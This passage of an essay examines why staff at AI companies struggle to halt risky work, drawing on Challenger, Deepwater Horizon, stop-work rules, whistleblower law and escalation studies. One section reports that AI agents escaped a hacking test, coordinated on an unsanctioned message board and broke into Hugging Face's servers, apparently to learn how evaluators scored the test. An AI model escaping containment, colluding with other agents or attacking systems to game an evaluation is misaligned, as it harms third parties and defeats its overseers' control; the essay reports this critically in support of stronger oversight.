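One sign of social pressure is that people give a different estimate in private from the one they give in a meeting. Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, told his boss before the Challenger launch that it was too cold to fly, but neither of them raised the objection on the prelaunch call. The next morning, Powers told a colleague that the astronauts didn't have "more than a fifty-fifty chance". William Riehl, another Marshall engineer, wrote in his notes during the call that he was surprised Marshall wanted to fly when Thiokol didn't. If a researcher tells a meeting that the risk is 1% and tells a friend that evening that it is 8%, he may disagree less than it seems with a colleague who wants to halt the project. He might have changed his mind, but then he should be able to say what changed it.

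It is also suspicious when someone's decision changes but their estimate of the risk doesn't. Lund testified that he couldn't prove the motor would fail, which is different from saying he had come to think it was safe. Mason recalled a calm discussion of the engineering facts that ended in a judgement call, so the sign isn't conclusive even here, but people who have been persuaded by evidence can usually say what it was.

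Ana can ask Ben what test result would bring him above 4%, and he can ask what would bring her below it. If they can both answer, the disagreement is probably honest, and they may have found a test worth running. If Ben responds to each result by asking for another test, something other than his estimate of the risk may be keeping him from stopping. Ana's objection may also rest on something else if no result would reassure her.

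Both should also apply the same standard to good and bad news. As Aerossurance notes, Thiokol's engineers had earlier used much of the same data to support launching, so NASA had a fair reason to ask what had changed. Ben's estimate is less trustworthy if it fell when his manager announced a launch date, since the date has no bearing on whether the run is safe. Ana might ask whether she would still say 10% if the run belonged to someone she liked better.

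Silence in a meeting is poor evidence of what people think. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, the NASA manager Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Russell told The Public's Radio that he still regrets not saying, "There's a dissenting view here." The NASA officials listening in Florida and Alabama didn't know that the engineers in Utah still opposed the launch.

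## What an objection costs the person who raises it

Suppose Ana objects in the meeting, as Russell still wishes he had, and asks for Ben's run to wait. Her colleagues may take her next warning less seriously, her managers may stop including her in important decisions, or the company may fire her. Each of these adds to s, the cost of asking, and losing influence also lowers q the next time she asks.

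### Goodwill as a budget

Colleagues who trust Ana will put up with a delayed run or an extra week of tests on her word. But each request uses up some of their goodwill, and she may need it later for a more serious one. The psychologist Edwin Hollander described a similar idea, idiosyncrasy credit, in 1958. People earn credit with a group by being useful and following its norms, which lets them depart from those norms later without losing their standing.

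Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of getting a run stopped, and every objection lowers her chance next time by ten percentage points. She has a minor worry about another team's run, and stopping it would be worth $1 million to the company, so raising the worry has an expected value of 0.4 × $1 million = $400,000. But if she later has to object to Ben's run, where stopping is worth $6 million, her chance will be 30% instead of 40%, an expected loss of 0.1 × $6 million = $600,000. She should therefore raise the minor worry only if the chance that she will have to object to Ben's run is below two in three.

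Some objections earn goodwill. If a question saves another team a week of wasted computing, that team will be happier to hear from the person who asked it in future. Members of a safety team also share goodwill to some extent, because project owners who have heard three objections from the team in a month may groan at the fourth, whoever raises it.

People can lose goodwill for justified objections, because most of the runs they object to would have gone fine. If someone objects to five runs that each have a 10% chance of an accident, all five objections are justified, but there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the runs would have gone wrong. Colleagues who judge the objector by what would have happened will then decide that he or she worries about nothing.

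There is also a good argument against saving objections for serious cases. People who never object lose the habit, and Ana's plan works only if she speaks up when the serious case arrives. By then she may have had practice talking herself out of ten smaller worries. Suppose Ben's run is certain to come. If she stays quiet about the minor worry and objects to Ben's run, the expected benefit is 0.4 × $6 million = $2.4 million. If she objects both times, it is $0.4 million + 0.3 × $6 million = $2.2 million. But if staying quiet the first time creates even a one-in-ten chance that she will stay quiet the second time, the $2.4 million falls to $2.16 million, and she does better by objecting to both. She also can't be sure in advance which of her worries is the serious one.

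How quickly objections use up goodwill probably varies a lot between companies. One Anthropic researcher who regularly tells colleagues that the world's approach to AI is reckless hasn't lost much goodwill by doing so, but wouldn't expect the same elsewhere. The researcher is also criticizing the whole industry rather than one colleague's project.

### Losing influence or the job itself

A sidelined employee keeps her salary but loses the means to change anything, such as invitations to meetings, computing time or a say in launches. Her managers may be leaving her out because planning is easier without the person who slows things down, rather than to punish her. They can nearly always give another reason for a reorganisation.

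Companies can sideline a whole team in this way. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives prioritise a safety team at first, then lose enthusiasm as commercial incentives take over and gradually cut its funding. Some members speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article gives Meta and Google as earlier examples. In this account, the team loses funding before anyone complains publicly, so its loss of influence is partly a cause of the protest as well as a result of it.

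An employee who is dismissed loses her salary and, at an AI company, possibly very valuable shares. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law offered him little protection.

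An employer's motive is often hard to establish. Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either. They still have to decide whether to object to the next launch.

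### The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings before it

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluators scored the test, rather than at stealing the answers.

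Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

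A longer Chinese-language account of the Times report, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that staff had been raising concerns about testing for months. The two employees said the company either ignored these concerns or acted too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised that it needed to move faster.

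The executives cited a release date, and a stranger with the same evidence might well have received the same answer. So the episode is better evidence of a low q than of a high s, and neither account reports that OpenAI punished the two employees. But repeated refusals can also silence employees, who may reasonably conclude that asking again is pointless. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff who took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

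Reporters look for ignored warnings after an accident, but rarely after a test that went fine. It is unclear how many other warnings the executives received, or whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents. Still, the two employees were asking for something much cheaper than cancelling the project. In Ana's example, a monitoring system that cost $500,000 and averted half of a $200 million loss would be worth buying if the chance of that loss was above 0.5%.

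Outside researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI had a mixed reception as well. In September 2026 the team of Patrick Wardle, an analyst at a nonprofit that studies security risks, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations. According to 凤凰网, their report stalled in OpenAI's official programme until Wardle contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who all responded promptly. The evidence had not changed, so the obstacle was quite clearly social, and Wardle overcame it through his friends.

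Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was pitiful how far another security firm, Hacktron, had gone to demonstrate a weakness. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. The firm's researchers could ignore his annoyance more easily than someone who works for him could.

Researchers' objections do sometimes lead OpenAI to change its plans. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised concerns about its safety. It had already paused training of its most advanced models. It is hard to know whether the same concerns would have stopped a release in the spring, before the agents had attacked anyone.

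### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

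Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been integral to OpenAI until the week before. They said that staff could previously disagree openly and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They asked OpenAI to reaffirm that culture and state clearly how employees may work with outsiders.

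Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access once she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes.

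Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to spot bad behaviour. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

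OpenAI disputes this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details, and it did not link the firings to METR or to Hugging Face.

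The company may have had good reasons. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would want to guard. Employees had complained for years that OpenAI's security was too lax, and a company that tightens security must enforce rules on people used to looser ones.

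The public evidence doesn't settle whether the three broke OpenAI's rules, whether those rules were clear at the time, or whether OpenAI would have fired someone less inconvenient for the same conduct. Neither side says OpenAI fired them for asking it to halt a project.

The firings could still discourage such requests, because employees have to guess the reasons for them. Suppose Ana would lose 40 units if she were fired, on top of the 3 she already loses by asking. If she thinks objecting has a 1% chance of getting her fired, s rises to 3.4. If she thinks the chance is 10%, s rises to 7. Since success is worth 10 to her, she would need a 34% chance of persuading Ben before she spoke in the first case, and a 70% chance in the second. Wang told OpenAI's remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why". Employees who don't know exactly which rule the three broke can't just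 follow it and stop worrying, so they may avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including parts of their own jobs.

The evidence that staff are afraid comes mainly from the three people OpenAI fired, who know the company well but have an obvious grievance. They mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Signing is safer when hundreds of others do it too, since a company can't easily fire them all. But Ana can't get hundreds of signatures on a letter about Ben's run, because only a handful of people have seen the plans.

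### Leaving or staying

Someone who expects a refusal may decide to leave. Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

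David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, used *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) to urge safety-minded staff to resign.

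Coxon's resignation achieved more than most internal memos could. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Within days, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill that his resignation had largely motivated, according to Semafor's sources (cited in LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). But the next researcher to resign may not reach as many people. Several researchers had publicly resigned with similar warnings before Coxon, and he resigned soon after two companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's systems.

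If Ana resigns, she also loses her chance to persuade Ben about this run or any later one, and she probably wouldn't hear about the next dangerous run. Korbak and colleagues similarly write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". The same day Bengio told such people to leave, the three urged their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission.

How much the company loses when Ana leaves depends on who replaces her. It loses little if her replacement is equally careful. But if many careful people leave, those who remain will be calmer on average, and anyone still worried will see fewer colleagues who look worried.

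Critics argue that safety researchers who stay at AI companies help to reassure the public. Their employers may limit what they say in interviews, and listeners who hear only cheerful talk about technical progress may conclude that the scientists have things under control. One safety researcher at Google DeepMind agrees that this is a real drawback but thinks staying is still worthwhile, because public appearances are a small part of what he can achieve there. He expects that an employee who kept saying inflammatory things in interviews would lose permission to give them before losing the job. Both sides could be right about different people. But anyone with a large salary has a reason to overestimate the good they do by staying, so it is fair to ask a researcher who defends staying to name a decision they changed.

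Some people stay and speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also posted in support and wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. As team leaders, they may have more freedom to say this than a new recruit.

### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

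A company's internal channels are the most immediate protection for an employee who objects. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns through these channels in ways their policies cover. Such a channel can ensure that somebody reads Ana's concern, but not that they agree with it. The two employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring reached top executives and received an answer.

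Existing law protects California whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government or raise the matter inside their company, but not when they go to the press or a private organisation, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI. He thinks sharing information with outside safety groups probably shouldn't be protected. Nolan, who quotes him, judged from what was known in early October that the three OpenAI researchers probably wouldn't qualify for protection. An evaluator like METR, which OpenAI had invited in, doesn't fit neatly into either category.

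California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more specific to AI. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk. To be protected, employees must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

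The law may not help Ana much. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the accident she fears would cost $200 million. The law also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. Talking privately to Ben, the natural first step, might not count as a protected report because he is neither her manager nor responsible for safety.

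From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires an employer who dismisses a whistleblower to prove that it had another, justified reason. That would help when the employer's motive is hidden, because the employer usually has the records. But Ana would be covered only if she reported a breach, and she could rely on these rules more easily in a European office than in San Francisco.

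The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the proposals, because many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal yet. Three broader bills on frontier AI were also before Congress in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could remain in force alongside them.

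None of these rules can protect Ana from much of what she fears. The European directive lists ostracism as a form of retaliation, but a court would struggle to do anything about teammates who answer her messages a little more slowly or stop asking her to lunch. It would struggle even more with a manager who sincerely believes that someone else is better suited to the next project. A law also can't restore the goodwill she lost by raising a false alarm.

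Protection against dismissal would still be worth having. If Ana puts the chance of losing her job at 10%, a guarantee she trusts would cut s from 7 to 3. But at a 20% chance of persuading Ben, asking is worth only 2 to her, so she would keep quiet even with the guarantee.

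## Giving every worker the authority to stop work

Protecting workers from being fired for raising an objection doesn't make their colleagues agree with it. Drilling rigs, nuclear sites and some research laboratories let workers halt dangerous work without that agreement. Under stop-work authority, every worker has a standing right, and sometimes a duty, to halt any work they believe is unsafe, including other people's. New recruits have this authority as much as managers do.

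### From the halt to the restart

The US rule on offshore drilling, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), gives everyone on a rig "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal" to stop work that creates an imminent danger. The danger has to be one that a reasonable person could expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Berkeley Lab, a national research laboratory in California, has a similar policy for its scientists. The two procedures follow roughly the same steps, which address different parts of the objector's problem:

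| Step | What happens | What it could spare the objector |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Anyone can call a stop, and the people doing the work must comply | Having to persuade the project owner first |
| Notify | The objector tells managers | Seeming to go behind the project owner's back |
| Investigate | Managers assess the hazard, sometimes with safety staff | Having to prove the danger alone |
| Correct | The team fixes any hazard the investigation confirms | Being the person who killed the project |
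| Resume | Someone with the authority to do so restarts the work | Blame for an endless delay |
| No reprisal | The employer promises not to punish the objector | Fear of losing their job |

Offshore, one person the company has named in advance decides when work can restart and must record the decision in writing. At Berkeley Lab, managers must resolve any differences of professional opinion and brief everyone affected, and the safety department must agree to the restart.

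With this authority, Ana can be sure of halting Ben's run, but she wants it to stay halted until it is safe, so q becomes the chance that the investigation agrees with her. If that is 40%, q × v is 4, which is more than the 3 she stands to lose, so she calls a stop. But shutting down a whole team's work is more conspicuous than speaking privately to Ben. If that raises s to 5, she keeps quiet even though she has the power to stop him.

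Berkeley Lab has a milder option, which it calls pausing. If someone in a laboratory is worried about what a colleague is doing, they can ask for a pause, and the two can talk it over and carry on once they agree it is safe. They don't need to involve managers or the safety department. This would be much easier for Ana than a formal stop, though it wouldn't help if she trusted Ben's reassurances too readily.

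Other employers keep the formal procedure but lower the threshold for using it. The *Hanford Stop Work Procedure*, from the Hanford Site, a former plutonium plant in Washington state, lets employees stop work when they think instructions need clarifying or want to propose extra precautions. Weapons Complex Monitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* reports that one employee who was worried about beryllium, a toxic metal, halted work at the site's waste tanks for about a day.

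### Why nobody stopped work on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 men. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. All three companies had stop-work policies. The *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) by BOEMRE, the offshore regulator, states that every witness who testified knew about the authority to stop work, but nobody used it that day.

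The crew had reasons to stop work that evening. They tested whether the cement in the well would hold back oil and gas, and found a difference in pressure between two pipes that should have alerted them to a problem. They discussed it, ran a second test and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. At about 7:45 pm they concluded that the test had succeeded. They didn't notice that the well was flowing until 9:42 pm, minutes before the explosions.

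BOEMRE called the failure to stop work a contributing cause of the blowout, but found no evidence that anyone on board had identified a risk that would warrant shutting down. Fear and embarrassment therefore explain little here, because people can't be afraid to mention a danger they haven't recognised. The inspection company Lloyd's Register had audited Transocean the month before the blowout and found strong mutual trust among the rig's crews. It also warned that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know."

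Bonuses may have made the crew less inclined to look for problems. Transocean based 60% of its rig workers' bonuses on cost-related measures and 20% on safety. The investigators thought this created conflicting priorities, although they found no evidence that the company had directly rewarded anyone for delaying maintenance.

In a later investigation, the US Chemical Safety Board argued that stop-work authority won't succeed if workers don't understand the specific risks of the job (CSB, 2016). It also pointed out that the offshore rule regulators introduced after the disaster requires the kind of programme that BP and Transocean already had.

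Fear does explain some other cases. In November 2012 an explosion killed several workers on a Black Elk Energy production platform in the Gulf. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and federal investigators noted that fear of losing their jobs had kept them from stopping work. Workers at a California refinery that had a fire in 1999 told the CSB they felt pressure not to stop work because of what stopping would cost the company.

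A duty to stop work might seem to solve this, since Ana could tell Ben that the rules left her no choice. It would also make silence riskier. Suppose she would lose 20 units if the accident happened and people knew she had said nothing. At a 10% chance of an accident, she would lose 2 units on average by staying silent. At her original 20% chance of persuading Ben, she would gain 2 units on average by asking but lose 3, for a net loss of 1. That is less than she would lose by staying silent, so she would ask.

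But she could also avoid the blame by never looking at Ben's plans. The CSB warned that a badly designed programme can encourage workers to ignore activities they might otherwise have to stop. Managers can also blame workers after an accident for not stopping something the workers didn't know was dangerous. British rules give offshore safety representatives powers but no duty to use them. In Norway a safety representative can halt work and isn't liable for the employer's losses. Given what happened on the Deepwater Horizon, a right without a duty seems better suited to hazards that are hard to recognise.

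### Crews who stop work all the time

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry to find out what helps and hinders stopping work. They concluded that stopping depends on more than a worker's willingness. Credibility, job security, disagreement about the risk and fear of how others would react all mattered, as did support from managers and the team. A written policy helped because workers could cite it as their reason for stopping. Ana might likewise find it easier to tell Ben that she was following a procedure than that she doubted his judgement.

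The focus groups relied on what people remembered and were willing to say in front of colleagues. David Provan, one of the researchers, later acknowledged on The Safety of Work podcast (*How are stop work decisions made?*) that his team had never watched anyone make such a decision.

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Jop Havinga spent three months at a water utility and rode along with six crews who repaired leaks and burst pipes. He recorded a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the assigned time with the usual people, or decided not to. Crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

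Operators stopped work because another crew had better equipment, the job needed more people, their shift would end before the job was done, or the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. They usually didn't think of these as safety decisions, even when the change made the job safer. An operator called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and moved on to the next job. The dispatchers took the operator's word for it, and stopping didn't make anyone stand out.

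Safety procedures had much less effect. Crews had to complete checklists before certain hazardous jobs, and all but one said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible. They carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same item. Havinga saw a checklist requirement stop a job only once, when an operator discovered that a repair was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer. He already knew the rule and didn't open the checklist. Stopping made sense to him because the dispatchers could arrange an observer so that a crew could do the job more safely.

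Havinga and colleagues concluded that the crews stopped easily because they saw stopping as a step towards finishing the job properly. When stopping offered no better way to do the job, they tended to continue. They were also reluctant to stop if customers had no water, if no other crew was free for an urgent job, or if they had already dug a hole. The hole is a better reason to continue than Ben's eight months of preparation, since an open hole endangers passers-by and, if the crew filled it in, somebody would have to dig it again.

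The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers acknowledged that it is hard to know how far their findings apply elsewhere. They also counted a crew that ran out of time as stopping work, just like one that feared an injury, so the high frequency of stops doesn't show that workers readily object to danger. A leaking water meter can often wait until the next day, and there is usually another crew to send. On the podcast, Provan gave the example of a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers on board, and Havinga agreed that there are probably many difficult decisions too.

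The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. People in a focus group about stopping work for safety are likely to recall the occasions when it was hard, whereas a researcher riding along with workers also sees the times when they stopped without hesitation. Havinga suspected that organisations could make many of the hard decisions easy by arranging work differently, but his study doesn't test this because the utility already arranged its work that way when he arrived.

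### Teaching flight crews to challenge the captain

Another approach is to train workers to be more assertive. Airlines have done this through crew resource management, teamwork training that in its early years heavily emphasised speaking up to superiors. Havinga and colleagues reviewed the research and report that some of these programmes made people more willing to challenge a superior during training exercises, but that studies haven't found crew resource management as a whole to improve safety, in aviation or anywhere else.

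They took this as a sign that training individuals to be assertive isn't enough to reduce accidents. That may be right, since the outcome also depends on whether the captain listens and whether the airline supports the person who spoke up. But accidents are so rare that a real benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose an airline averages one serious accident every two million flights and training halves the rate. Over four million flights it would expect one accident instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training also covers other skills, so the overall results can't isolate the effect of assertiveness.

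A course like this might make Ana's conversation with Ben less awful, but it would help her more if Ben also took one on how to listen.

### Would it work in an AI company?

When a reader suggested in 2023 that AI companies adopt stop-work authority, Arnold replied that this was his dream but was several steps away from achievable. More than three years later, no leading AI company appears to have given every employee that authority. The closest public example is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms from its automated monitor. The rule lets certain teams pause an activity, but Ana's worry about a run that starts next month wouldn't set off the monitor.

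The companies already have much of the technology they would need. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system behind the 35-second shutdown. The system connects to every research job in which a model is producing output, and that output also stops if the system fails. But such a system helps Ana only if she is allowed to use it or can reach someone who is.

A training run is also easier to interrupt than many industrial jobs. Engineers already stop runs for mundane reasons such as faulty hardware and restart them from a saved copy of the model. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaders have paused some reinforcement learning, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that they have put off the initial training of their next model until at least January.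 Stopping can't undo what a model has already done outside its test environment, but it needn't destroy Ben's eight months of work.

Because a pause is cheap, it can be worthwhile at a much lower risk than cancelling the run. Suppose two days' pause for a review costs $200,000, and the review would catch a dangerous run half the time and never condemn a safe one. Catching a dangerous run saves $96 million on average, as before. With p as the chance of an accident, the pause is worthwhile when

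p × 0.5 × $96 million > $200,000,

or when p is above about 0.4%. The threshold for cancelling was 4%. So even if Ben puts the risk at only 1%, he should accept the pause by his own estimate, and he and Ana don't have to settle their disagreement first.

But the review may be much less reliable than that, because the hazard is often invisible. The rig's crew misjudged the well even with pressure readings in front of them. Ana is worried about what a model might learn to do, and there may be nothing to measure until the model does it. The offshore definition of imminent danger wouldn't help her much either, since she expects a $200 million loss, not necessarily a death or an oil spill.

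The US Chemical Safety Board argued that losing a critical barrier, one of the layers of protection between a hazard and an accident, should justify stopping work even when no danger is imminent. This standard might work better at an AI company than one that requires imminent danger. The barriers might include a working monitor and a test environment with no route to the internet, and an engineer can check whether these are in place without estimating the probability of disaster.

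The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in had noticed a missing barrier of this kind. With stop-work authority, they could have halted the tests until somebody fixed the monitoring. This might not have prevented the break-in, but the executives would have had to justify restarting the tests rather than just explain why they couldn't wait.

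Deciding when to restart is hard if experts disagree. A chemist can test whether a gas line still leaks, but Ana and Ben could study the same results for a week and still disagree. If only Ben's manager has to approve the restart, the run may resume within the hour. If everyone has to agree, as at Berkeley Lab, Ana could hold up a safe run indefinitely.

The person who stops a project may also not understand it. The water utility's dispatchers trusted the crews largely because the crews could see the job. In an AI company, the team that wants to continue a run usually has the best view of it. If each of 100 employees has a 1% chance of halting a run because of a misunderstanding, there will be one mistaken pause per run on average, costing $200,000. The company could afford that, but after twenty such pauses, project owners might treat the next one as a formality.

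A company could start with a narrower right, under which anyone who has read the plans for a run can require a short pause if a safeguard on an agreed list is missing. This would prevent most pauses based on misunderstandings and leave less room for argument. But Ana couldn't use this right if every safeguard on the list was working and she still thought the run was too dangerous.

Any version of this authority depends on staff believing that they won't suffer for using it. That may be hard at OpenAI after the firings of October 2026, whatever the reasons for them. Operators at the water utility knew of colleagues who had stopped work because they were tired and hadn't been punished for it. Employees of an AI company won't have examples like that until someone halts a run, perhaps by mistake, and the others see how managers treat that person.

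## Stopping rules set in advance and decisions by outsiders

Even with stop-work authority, Ana has to decide in the moment whether to use it against a colleague. A company can make that decision easier by agreeing before the work begins on a stopping rule, a condition under which the project must pause or end. It can also leave the decision to people who didn't build the project.

With a rule in place, Ana can point out that Ben's run has failed a test he accepted months ago, without asking him for a favour or questioning his judgement. Suppose this raises her chance of success, q, from 20% to 80% and reduces what she loses by speaking, s, from 3 to 1. Then q × v = 8, far more than s. An outsider helps because someone who hasn't spent eight months on the run has no need to prove that the time was well spent.

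### A test that both sides accept

A stopping rule can also settle an honest disagreement. Suppose Ana still puts the chance of an accident at 10% and Ben puts it at 1%, but they agree on a test. They expect 80% of dangerous runs to fail it, along with 10% of safe ones. Their estimates would then change as follows:

| | Before the test | If the run fails | If the run passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
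| Ben | 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |

Stopping is worthwhile if the risk is above 4%. Both should therefore want to stop if the run fails and continue if it passes, even though they never agree on how large the risk is.

They need to settle this before they see the result, because afterwards Ben will have a motive to find fault with the test if the run failed, and Ana will if it passed. The test also has to be informative. If only 20% of dangerous runs failed it, a pass would leave Ana's estimate at 9%, and she would have no reason to accept the rule.

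### Experiments on getting people to stop

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation of commitment. Participants making marketing decisions for a beer company chose a product to support, learned that it had done badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. Three techniques worked best: setting minimum targets beforehand and changing course if the product missed them, making failure less threatening to the person who had made the choice, and judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. A company could combine these by promising Ben that stopping under the rule won't count against him.

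Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied managers deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*. Those who had launched the product tended to stay committed to it despite strong evidence that they should withdraw it. Committing them in advance to a stopping rule reduced this tendency, as did bringing in a new decision-maker.

But a new decision-maker may not be enough. In *Stuck in the Past* (2006), Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin found that early optimism about a product could lead people to persist with it even if they hadn't made the original decision. A manager who has heard Ben praise his run for eight months may be nearly as attached to it as he is. Ideally, an outsider should see the evidence before hearing the team's case for the project.

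These decisions were about imaginary products, but Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for the same pattern in nine years of data from 132 California banks in *Escalation at the Credit Window*. When senior managers left, their banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. This fits the idea that managers who made a loan are slow to admit it has failed. But the researchers couldn't assign managers to banks at random, and new managers have their own reason to write off loans quickly, since they can blame the losses on their predecessors and make their own later results look better. A newcomer who takes over Ben's run might similarly be too willing to cancel it.

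Clinical trials combine the two remedies. A committee that isn't running the trial checks the results as they come in, guided by limits set in advance, and can recommend stopping. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this, and in 1989 its monitoring board recommended stopping two of the drugs early. In the final count, 63 of about 750 patients on those two drugs had died, compared with 26 of a similar number on a placebo. The board had clearer evidence than an AI company often has, because deaths are easy to count and both groups were large.

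### What the AI companies' frameworks promise

Frontier safety frameworks are meant to work as stopping rules, but the largest companies' frameworks leave company leaders a lot of discretion. Two of these companies loosened their frameworks or began rewriting them in 2026.

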